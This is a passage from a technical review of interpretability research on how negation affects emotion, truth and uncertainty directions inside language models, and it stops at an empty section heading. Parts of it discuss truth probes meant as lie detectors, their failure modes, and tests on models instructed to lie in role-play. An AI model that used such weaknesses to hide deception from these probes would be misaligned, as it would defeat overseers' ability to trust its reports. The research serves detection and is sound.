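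The readings depend on more than individual words. In one test, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for more, with the rest of the text identical. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the number. In later layers, the projection onto the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose. In another test, a user describes a marriage as going really well or really badly, then mentions an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers differed mainly at the word "good" or "hard", while late layers still differed during the description of the party.

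For negation, Sofroniew and colleagues compared a user who reports feeling an emotion with one who reports not feeling it. At the emotion word, the two versions had similar, positive projections in early layers. By late layers, the projection was still strongly positive in the version without "not". In the negated version, it had attenuated to near zero but had not reversed.

At "now", the last word of the user's statement, the affirmative and negated versions already differed in early layers. At the colon before the reply, both the emotion and the difference between versions appeared only in later layers. The contrast between "now" and the emotion word makes sense because what the vector measures at "now" must have come from other tokens, and attention may already have brought in the effect of "not".

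Unlike the GPT-2 test, this design includes an affirmative version of the negated sentence. It still has no control that adds a non-negating word, such as "also feeling happy". But the drop is large, from strongly positive to near zero, so the presence of an extra word seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why one projection reverses and the other disappears

A sentiment direction runs from negative to positive, so both ends have a meaning. A "happy" vector has happiness at one end, but its other end need not represent any particular feeling. The same change inside a model can therefore look like a switch from positive to negative on the sentiment direction, but only like a loss of happiness on the "happy" vector.

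Tigges and colleagues discuss whether models have one sentiment direction, running from negative to positive, or separate directions for positive and negative sentiment. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. They note that if $x is that direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, then $p = x + y$ is a direction for positive sentiment and $n = x - y$ is one for negative sentiment. The pair $x, y$ therefore contains the same information as the pair $p, n$.

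Suppose $x$ and $y$ have length one and are at right angles, and the activation for "happy" is $x + y$. Negation might reverse the sentiment and keep the charge, giving $x - y$, or it might remove both, giving zero. The projections, with each direction scaled to length one, are:

| Phrase | Sentiment $y$ | Positive vector $p$ | Negative vector $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | +1 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Not happy, if sentiment reverses | −1 | 0 | +1.4 |
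| Not happy, if emotion disappears | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive vector drops to zero in both cases, but the negative vector rises only if the sentiment reverses, so only the negative vector distinguishes them.

Real emotion vectors fall between the two-ended and the one-ended case. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions removes much of what they have in common, including any general emotional charge. As a result, opposites such as joy and sadness have negative cosine similarities, as Sofroniew and colleagues found. If the similarity were −0.5, replacing joy with equally strong sadness would change the joy projection from +1 to −0.5. A projection near zero for "not happy" therefore suggests that the model does not treat the phrase as "sad", which would be reasonable, since "not happy" also covers neutral moods.

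Opposites among these vectors don't always match everyday opposites either. *Gemotions*, a replication in Google's open-weight model Gemma4-31B, found the strongest opposition between "disturbed" and "smug", at −0.80. "Optimistic" and "upset" were nearly as opposed, while "happy" and "sad" were not among the ten most opposed pairs.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built a sentiment axis from single-emotion vectors in two small Qwen2.5 models. They took the average vector for joy, love, excitement and gratitude and subtracted the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. They also trained a probe only on projections onto the eight separate vectors, and it classified tweets as positive or negative with 89 and 91% accuracy. A group of emotion vectors thus contains much of the information in a sentiment direction. If "not happy" had a negative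 projection onto the axis, the projections onto the separate vectors could show whether sadness had risen or joy had only fallen.

Different neutral points may also contribute to the difference. Tigges and colleagues measured from the mean activation, whereas the emotion result is a projection near zero, and zero is not always neutral for an emotion vector. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, read emotion vectors on 12 scenarios and found that each vector had its own large offset. With raw projections, the intended emotion never ranked first. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average across the scenarios, it ranked in the top 15 of 171 every time. Hollowell added this correction only after the original analysis failed, and treats the improvement as suggestive. If Claude's vectors have similar offsets, a projection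 near zero could be slightly above or below a neutral sentence's projection.

The two tests also differ in model, wording and layers, so they cannot show that one model reverses emotions and another erases them. Testing both kinds of direction on the same sentences in the same model would answer much of the question.

### Replications in open-weight models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the negation test on it. Several researchers have made emotion vectors for open models, but the main replications did not include the test. Hong reproduced only the first part of the study, in Llama 3.1 8B, and the negation test is in the second part. *Gemotions* covers the relations between the vectors, their projections on ordinary text and a steering experiment.

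Hollowell came closest to replicating the findings. He generated 205,200 new stories and followed the original procedure in Gemma 2 27B, a base model without chat training. The main axis of variation again ran from negative to positive emotions, and it correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. However, he had not saved the activation lengths needed to calculate cosine similarities for the token-by-token readings, so he lists those findings, including negation, as unreplicated in Gemma.

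His results still help in planning a replication. When he searched ordinary text for the highest projections on the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors, most of the passages had no relevant emotional content. The projections peaked on contractions such as "don't", "didn't" and "couldn't", and on citation or figure markers. Adding "not" might therefore raise the projection on such a vector even if the model understood that the person was not desperate. Testing a negated sentence without emotion, such as "The shop isn't open", would reveal the problem.

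Peaks also rarely fell on emotion words. Among the documents with the highest projections, 148 contained the name of the vector's emotion, but the peak fell on that word in only 9. For 36 of the 171 vectors, the highest peak was on the digit in an anonymised name such as "NAME_1". This may be because the model stores sentiment at names, as Tigges and colleagues described, or it may be an artefact of the anonymisation. Hollowell's data do not show which explanation is correct.

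The right layer for the test is likely to differ between models. In Gemma 2, the correlation with human pleasantness ratings was already 0.48 in the fixed vectors that tokens have before the first layer. The relations between emotion vectors changed sharply between layers 22 and 26 of 46 and then became stable. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two other open models. According to Hollowell, Apertus-8B showed a similar transition around the middle, while Gemma-4-E4B showed no sharp transition. A single layer at two-thirds depth could therefore come after the point where one model resolves the negation but before the point where another does, so a replication should publish readings from every layer.

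### "Don't think about it"

In the tests so far, negating a concept weakened or reversed it. Other experiments test whether forbidding a concept can keep it active. The idea comes from psychology, where people told not to think of a white bear tend to find the thought harder to avoid.

A prohibition is different from a denial, as Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) point out in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. "Don't mention the knife" does not deny that there is a knife, and a model has to keep track of knives in order to avoid mentioning them. The concept should therefore stay readable at the instruction. While the model writes about something else, the concept's projection should ideally be the same as if nobody had mentioned it.

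*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this second case in Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt asked the model to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. According to *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a stronger representation of "aquariums" when told to think about them than when told not to. That replication found the same difference in Google's model, and the difference was much more visible with two other methods of reading activations.

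A larger replication, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, covered 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Each concept vector was the activation just before the reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about aquariums", minus the average for other words. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each vector and the residual stream at every layer as the model wrote the sentence. The similarity was above the baseline in every model with "think", but near the baseline and often slightly positive with "don't think". The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers.

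The choice of baseline matters when the remaining similarity is this small. The layer-by-layer curves for Claude used a cosine similarity of zero as the baseline. The replication used the range of similarities for unrelated words such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope", which may not be centred on zero. A concept's similarity can therefore be slightly above zero and still fall within the range for words that never appeared in the prompt. At most, the "don't think" condition shows that the concept persists weakly. It doesn't show that the model represents the concept as strongly when told not to think about it as when asked to.

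The replication also included prompts that mentioned the word without asking the model to do anything with it. One pair said that the thing it names does or doesn't exist, and another that the user does or doesn't often think about it. The gaps within these pairs were much smaller, so most of the original gap seems to come from the request to think about something, and little from negation. The researchers suggest that the request simply marks the tokens after it as worth attention. They found the gap in models below one billion parameters and saw no clear trend with size, which they take as evidence against anything like self-awareness.

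Ramnauth and Scassellati found more persistence when the model was told not to mention something, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to distinguish prompts that evoke a concept from similar prompts that leave it out. They then applied the probes to prompts that forbid the concept, excluding cases where the model mentioned it anyway. Their measure is the probe's output for the forbidden concept minus its output when the concept is absent, so it can range from −1 to 1.

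The result depended strongly on which tokens were measured. At the last token, the difference peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and then faded in deeper layers. Averaged over all tokens, it peaked at 0.63 in layer 1 and stayed high through nearly the whole model. At the tokens associated with the concept, it reached 0.81 in layer 4. Both larger figures include the tokens that name the forbidden concept, where a high value is expected. The last token is the fairer test of what the model carries forward, and its pattern is closer to attenuation than persistence.

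The probes also detected some meaning beyond the words themselves, since prompts that forbade an indirect description, such as a large mammal living in the Arctic, raised their output by up to 0.53. Averaged over all tokens, the output for forbidden concepts approached that for concepts the prompt openly asked about, but this is not evidence that forbidding a concept strengthens it beyond an ordinary mention.

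### Does forbidding a word make it more likely?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reported such a strengthening in models' outputs. They tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts. A typical prompt asks for text about farm animals, says not to mention sheep, and continues with 0 to 1,024 tokens of distracting text about cows and pigs. They then measured the probability of "sheep" as the next word.

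They calculated the change in bits, where one bit means a doubling of the probability. For a forbidden word $X$ after distracting text of length $\ell$, the measure is

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{longest}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{longest}}$ is the average log probability of the forbidden word when the distracting text is among the longest 5%. Eight models showed a positive difference, which the researchers call ironic rebound. The rebound was strongest when the distracting text was related to the topic. Only GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little or negative rebound.

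These results show that a word is more likely soon after a prohibition than long after it, but not that the prohibition made it more likely than an ordinary mention would have. Language models often repeat recent words, and the instruction puts the forbidden word into the prompt. In the eight models with rebound, the effect fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractor lengths, as one would expect if recency were responsible. Mann and colleagues also describe a comparison with prompts that have no prohibition, but those prompts omit the word too. A better control would be "My brother sells sheep" in the same position. If "Do not mention sheep" made "sheep" more likely than that sentence did, the prohibition itself would have backfired.

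Mann and colleagues also looked for the cause of the rebound in Llama 3 8B Instruct by disabling its attention heads one at a time. Some heads lowered the probability of the forbidden word, most strongly around layers 8 to 13, while others raised it, most strongly in layers 12 to 17. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. A high projection for "sheep" in the middle layers could accompany either effect, so it would not show whether the model is about to mention sheep or avoid them.

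## Truth probes trained on affirmative sentences and tried on negated ones

Simple factual statements are a stricter test than reviews or moods because each is either true or false, so adding "not" should always reverse a truth probe's output. Researchers hoped to use such probes as lie detectors, but a detector that fails whenever a sentence contains "not" would be of little use. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how common this failure is and whether it comes from the probes or the models.

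### The first failures

The dispute began when Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The statements covered topics such as animals, cities and companies, and the probes did well even on a topic left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and tested them on negated versions of the statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false.

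The table gives the range of accuracies across the three late layers tested. About half of the statements in each set were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
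| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Affirmative, other topics | 43–56% |
| Negated company statements | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general. One of their candidates is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that feature would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. Explaining the scores near 37% requires a feature that tends to be negatively correlated with truth in sentences containing "not". A badly placed cut-off between "true" and "false" could explain a score near 50%, but not one near 37%.

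### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for that feature using simpler sentences and newer models, the versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their main set has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and a second set negates each one. To decide where to place their probes, they patched activations from a true statement into a run on a false one. The model's answer of "TRUE" or "FALSE" depended strongly on the activations at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, so they chose the full stop.

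In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true affirmative statements was opposite to the direction from false to true negated ones. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so affirmative statements that link closely associated things tend to be true, while negated ones tend to be false. In their view, later layers represent something nearer to truth itself.

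Negation also reverses the correlation between truth and the probability of the text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between truth and the log probability of the text is 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, it falls from 0.95 to −0.89. Negated statements can therefore show whether a supposed truth probe only detects likely text. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text, it did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

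Training the probes on both affirmative and negated statements about cities improved their average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain came on negated statements about Spanish words, so adding negated sentences to the training data mainly helped the probes classify other negated sentences.

The same remedy also worked without negation. Adding statements such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-seven" to training statements with "larger than" improved accuracy on datasets unrelated to numbers. True and false statements in these two sets also separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in the 70B model. The difficulty therefore extends beyond negation to any feature that correlates positively with truth in one kind of sentence and negatively in another.

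### The two-direction model

The improvement left open whether models have one truth direction for all statements or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed one direction that always points from false to true and another that reverses with polarity. They tested six topics, each in affirmative and negated form, and read the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the last token in layer 12. They approximate the activation for a statement as

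$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive one. Both come from a least-squares fit to the activations.

The product $\tau p$ is +1 when the city is actually in the country named, as in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 when it is not. It therefore carries the same information as the match in the earlier exclusive-or argument, and $t_P$ resembles the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suspected.

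Suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe only on affirmative statements. True statements lie at $\mu + t_G + t_P$ and false ones at $\mu - t_G - t_P$, so the probe points along $t_G + t_P$. The table shows the probe's scores when $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the shorter of the two has length one, and the probe is scaled to length one.

| Sentence | $\tau$ | $p$ | Activation minus $\mu$ | Score if $t_P$ is twice as long | Score if they are equal | Score if $t_G$ is twice as long |
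|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ | +2.2 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | $-t_G - t_P$ | −2.2 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | $-t_G + t_P$ | +1.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ | −1.3 | 0 | +1.3 |

The probe separates the affirmative sentences in all three cases. If $t_P$ is longer, it puts the negated sentences in exactly the wrong order, with the false "Paris is not in France" above the true "Paris is not in Australia". If the lengths are equal, both get a score of zero, so with real, noisy activations the probe would be at chance. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe works on negated sentences without having seen any. The probe's score for a true negated statement has the same sign as

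$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

This holds at any angle between the two directions. A researcher cannot tell from the affirmative training data which case applies, because both directions help equally to separate true affirmative statements from false ones.

The formula also accounts for the three stages in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction from false to true is $t_G + t_P$ for affirmative statements and $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones. These two directions are roughly opposite when $t_P$ is much longer than $t_G$, at right angles when the lengths are equal, and nearly the same when $t_G$ is much longer.

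This decomposition also shows why training on both affirmative and negated statements helps. With equal numbers of each, the true statements average $\mu + t_G$ and the false ones $\mu - t_G$, because the $t_P$ terms cancel. With three affirmative statements for every negated one, half of $t_P$ would remain. Levinstein and Herrmann added only 550 negated company statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, which by this calculation would leave 93% of $t_P$. Their probes were nonlinear, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but the imbalance may explain why adding negations helped so little.

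Bürger and colleagues tested their directions by fitting them on five topics and measuring the AUROC on the sixth. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it does not depend on the cut-off. Along $t_G$, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning that false negated statements almost always scored higher than true ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements did not separate true from false negated ones, as expected from the table when the two directions are about equally long.

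To check whether two directions are enough, the researchers averaged the activations for the true and for the false statements in each dataset and looked for the main axes of variation among these averages. The first two axes accounted for more than 60% of the variation and nearly coincided with $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not produce a third important axis. However, the two axes account for only about 10% of the variation in the original activations, most of which has nothing to do with truth. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in five other models, and they say truth has at least two dimensions.

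Their lie detector, TTPD, learns $t_G$ along with a separate direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. On new topics, its accuracy was 93.9%, no better than the 94.6% of logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement. TTPD outperformed logistic regression on less familiar material. When LLaMA3-8B played roles such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites, TTPD told clear lies from clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger later helped to show the limits of this success. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed.

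Some evidence also suggests that the formula is too simple. Bürger and colleagues found that comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, so the model may represent them as neither affirmative nor negated. The formula also treats true and false as exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes with separate "is true" and "is false" directions in 16 models. Exact opposites would have a cosine similarity of about −1, but the measured similarities were less negative, especially for the probe that worked best on new data.

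### More capable models or later layers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the early failures came from the models, not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on negations of the same statements. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B's chat version onwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. The researchers left out TTPD, partly because they expected the affirmative and general truth directions to converge in capable models.

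They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. In a control experiment on affirmative statements about animals, they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers, and one of the four probes still reached 0.58. The real model scored 1.0, so the control shows that training the model created the truth signal. It also shows that a model that has learned nothing can score slightly above 0.5.

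Bao and colleagues also probed each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements separated most clearly. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities, and one of their test sets contained negated ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both.

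They then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions proposed by Bürger and colleagues.

| Layer | Share along $t_P$ | Share along $t_G$ | Affirmative-trained probe on negated statements, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Near chance |
| 16 | Falling | Larger than $t_P$ | Correct |

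In the formula, the variation along a direction grows with the square of its length. The shares at layer 7 therefore make $t_P$ about twice as long as $t_G$, which is the reversed case in the Paris example. The two are equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

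Their claim that early probes mainly capture polarity needs qualification, because every training statement was affirmative, so polarity alone could not have separated the true ones from the false. At layer 7, the probe could learn whether the city and the country match. Determining the truth of a negated statement still requires combining that match with the model's polarity signal.

The layer sweep suggests that the capability results may partly reflect the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues took their readings at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 in its instruction-tuned version, close to where the two directions balance, so a small difference between topics could decide whether a probe scored just above or just below 0.5. Size alone is also a poor explanation, because Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer between the simple factual tasks, including negation, even in Gemma-2-2b,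 which has far fewer parameters than Llama-2-7B. However, a newer small model may be more capable than an older, larger one, and these experiments haven't shown that Llama-2-7B would succeed at a later layer.

Depth doesn't explain everything either. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of LLaMA 30b, well past the middle, and still found partly reversed probes. Their model was older, their statements were more varied, and they probed the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences could matter, as could the final layers' role in predicting the next word. Probing that model across its layers with the simpler city statements would help separate these explanations.

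The best layer to probe also varies with the model and the task. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on 14 new datasets, including statements joined by "and" or "or". Accuracy peaked at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Gemma-2-9B the accuracy of TTPD did not level off until layer 21. Logistic regression fluctuated more from layer to layer in Gemma, so modelling polarity can still be useful in a fairly capable model.

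Even a probe that handles negation may not detect truth in general. Poulis and colleagues found that their probe, trained on affirmative sentences, also worked on pairs of city facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Adding a question to the prompt about whether the statement was correct also changed the truth directions. For the simple factual tasks, the directions with the question were almost at right angles to those without it.

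### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a truth direction without using truth labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", exactly one of which must be true. If $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the affirmative and the negated statement, training minimises

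$$(1 - q^+ - q^-)^2 + \min(q^+, q^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second pushes the smaller one towards zero, so that the probe cannot output 0.5 every time.

A probe can satisfy both terms of the loss by detecting "not". If it gives every affirmative statement a 1 and every negated statement a 0, its loss is zero, but it is right only about half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost this result in the last layer of LLaMA 30b, where their probe gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and was 55% accurate. This happened even though they had centred and rescaled the two groups separately to hide the negation. Bürger and colleagues obtained 85% accuracy with the same method on new topics in LLaMA3-8B, so it does not always fail in this way, but their results differed greatly between runs.

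In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) developed a version that checks for such inconsistencies. Their statements are about social groups and other sensitive topics, and are labelled "safe" or "harmful" instead of "true" or "false". In one dataset of 1,250 statements, each pair differs by negation. The word "not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe cannot separate the two classes just by detecting that word.

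They add "Yes" or "No" to each statement, which gives four texts per pair. Let $s_Y$ and $s_N$ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ those for the harmful one. A consistent probe should treat "yes" to the safe statement like "no" to the harmful one, and the reverse. The researchers measure this with *polar consistency*:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_Y-h_N)^2+(s_N-h_Y)^2\big]\cdot \mathrm{sign}(s_Y-h_Y)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(h_N-s_N)$$

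The best value is close to zero, and a negative value means that the probe prefers the safe statement with one ending and the harmful one with the other. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also score zero, so they add a *contradiction index*:

$$CI = s_Y h_Y + s_N h_N$$

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe outputs 0.92 for "yes" to the safe statement and 0.14 for "yes" to the harmful one, with the remainder in each case for "no", the index is 0.20. If the "yes" outputs are 0.85 and 0.88, it is 0.77. A probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.5, and one that only detects "Yes" gets 1, so the index detects both shortcuts.

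As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so that one statement in each pair still had an extra token but the two no longer had opposite meanings. In the larger models, the "not" and "ttt" datasets differed on average by 0.274 in polar consistency and 0.322 in the contradiction index. The differences were only 0.030 and 0.073 between the "not" dataset and a mixed one that also contained rephrased opposites. The separation therefore depends on more than the extra token.

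However, the control does not fully isolate the meaning of "not", because a string like "ttt" is rare in this position and may disturb the representation of the whole sentence. An ordinary word such as "also" would be a fairer replacement, as explained earlier for sentiment. The comparison also includes only cases where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy. On the two main datasets, 19% of layers in the small models met this threshold, compared with 52% in the large ones.

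The two measures also give high scores for consistency in either direction. In the researchers' illustration, a model that firmly prefers the harmful statements scores almost as well as one that firmly prefers the safe ones. The method is therefore useful for finding contradictions, but it needs labels to tell whether the probe favors the harmful or the safe statements.

### What transfer shows about use

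If a probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones, that is good evidence that the model has combined the match with the polarity by that layer, since a linear probe cannot combine them itself. Failure is weaker evidence that the model has not combined them. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe's answers on negated statements were reversed, yet about a tenth of the truth-related variation already lay along $t_G$. A probe trained on both kinds of statement might find truth at a layer where one trained only on affirmative statements misses it.

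Neither result shows that the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. Levinstein and Herrmann follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding in requiring a representation of truth to contain information about truth, to play a part in the model's task and to be capable of being wrong. Probe accuracy bears only on the first requirement.

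Marks and Tegmark tested whether a probe's direction affects the model's output by adding it to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They measured how far the model's preference for "TRUE" or "FALSE" moved, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treated a false statement like a true one, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from affirmative city statements scored 0.77 for false statements and 0.90 for true ones. Adding negated statements to the training data raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.97. The directions from logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19 without negated statements and 0.33 and 0.52 with them, even though those probes classified the test statements about as well as the difference-of-means probes.

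These interventions show that some truth directions affect the answer, but they were tested only on affirmative statements about Spanish words. On affirmative statements, $t_G$ and $t_P$ push the answer the same way, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them the model uses. Adding $t_P$ to negated statements would be more informative. It should make the model more likely to call a negated statement false if later layers combine the match with polarity, but have little effect if they use only $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues leave interventions on the two directions to future work, and Bao and colleagues also do not settle the question of causality.

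A direction can also change a model's answer without representing truth. In the same model, the difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although probes trained on likely text classified truth poorly. Truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, which may be why this direction changed the answer.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can represent the truth of negated statements without using it. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes recovered the truth of the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly when asked about negated statements. Post-training corrected those answers.

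Laubrock swapped activations between versions of the same model to find where the repair took place. By the middle layers, the improvement was in the tokens after the statement, which contain the prompt's question and the positions where the model computes its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced.

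## Certainty and uncertainty directions under negation

In work on language models, "certainty" can mean confident wording, the model's confidence in its answer, or the truth of a statement. If a model answers "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney", the wording is confident and the statement is false, but the model may have low confidence in the answer and give "Canberra" on half of its other attempts. A direction labelled "certainty" could represent any of the three, and negation should affect each of them differently. "I am not certain that Canberra is the capital" sounds less confident than "Canberra is the capital", but the claim about Canberra is still true.

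### A direction for uncertain wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared uncertain wording with the model's own uncertainty. They define the uncertainty of the wording, or *verbal uncertainty*, as

$$VU(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

Here $P$ is the claim, $U$ is the answer, $C$ is the question, and the probability is what a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, a second language model rates how decisive each answer sounds. To measure the model's own uncertainty, the researchers sample ten answers to a question, group those with the same meaning and calculate the *semantic entropy*. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and about 2.3 if they all differ in meaning.

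They looked for a direction from certainty to uncertainty in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. For each model, they computed the difference-of-means direction from the questions it answered most confidently to those it answered least confidently. They took the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. The two groups separated clearly from the middle layers onwards, and the three question sets gave similar directions in those layers.

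Adding the direction to the activations made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more confident. When asked to name the third river bordering Manhattan, the model originally answered the Harlem River without expressing doubt. Adding the direction at low strength produced "I'm uncertain about the third river", a higher strength produced "I'm not certain", and the highest produced a reply that the model could not verify the name.

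The two kinds of uncertainty were only moderately correlated, and the correlation varied widely:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Some of the mismatch comes from how the researchers measure uncertainty. If a model declines to answer all ten times, its replies all mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0 even though the wording is as doubtful as possible. Llama 3.1 8B declined 43% of the PopQA questions but only 5% of the TriviaQA questions, which may explain much of the drop from 0.59 to 0.05.

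The remaining mismatch includes confident wrong answers. Ji and colleagues reduced these by adding the direction whenever the model was more uncertain than its wording suggested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% on average. On NQ-Open, it fell from 40% to 26%, while adding random vectors instead lowered it to 35%.

A single direction may still be too simple to represent certainty. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) found that assertive texts formed two clusters in a small Llama model, one emotional and one logical. Only the logical cluster overlapped with expressions of certainty, and only partly. However, they had only 25 highly assertive texts.

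### Stated confidence and accuracy

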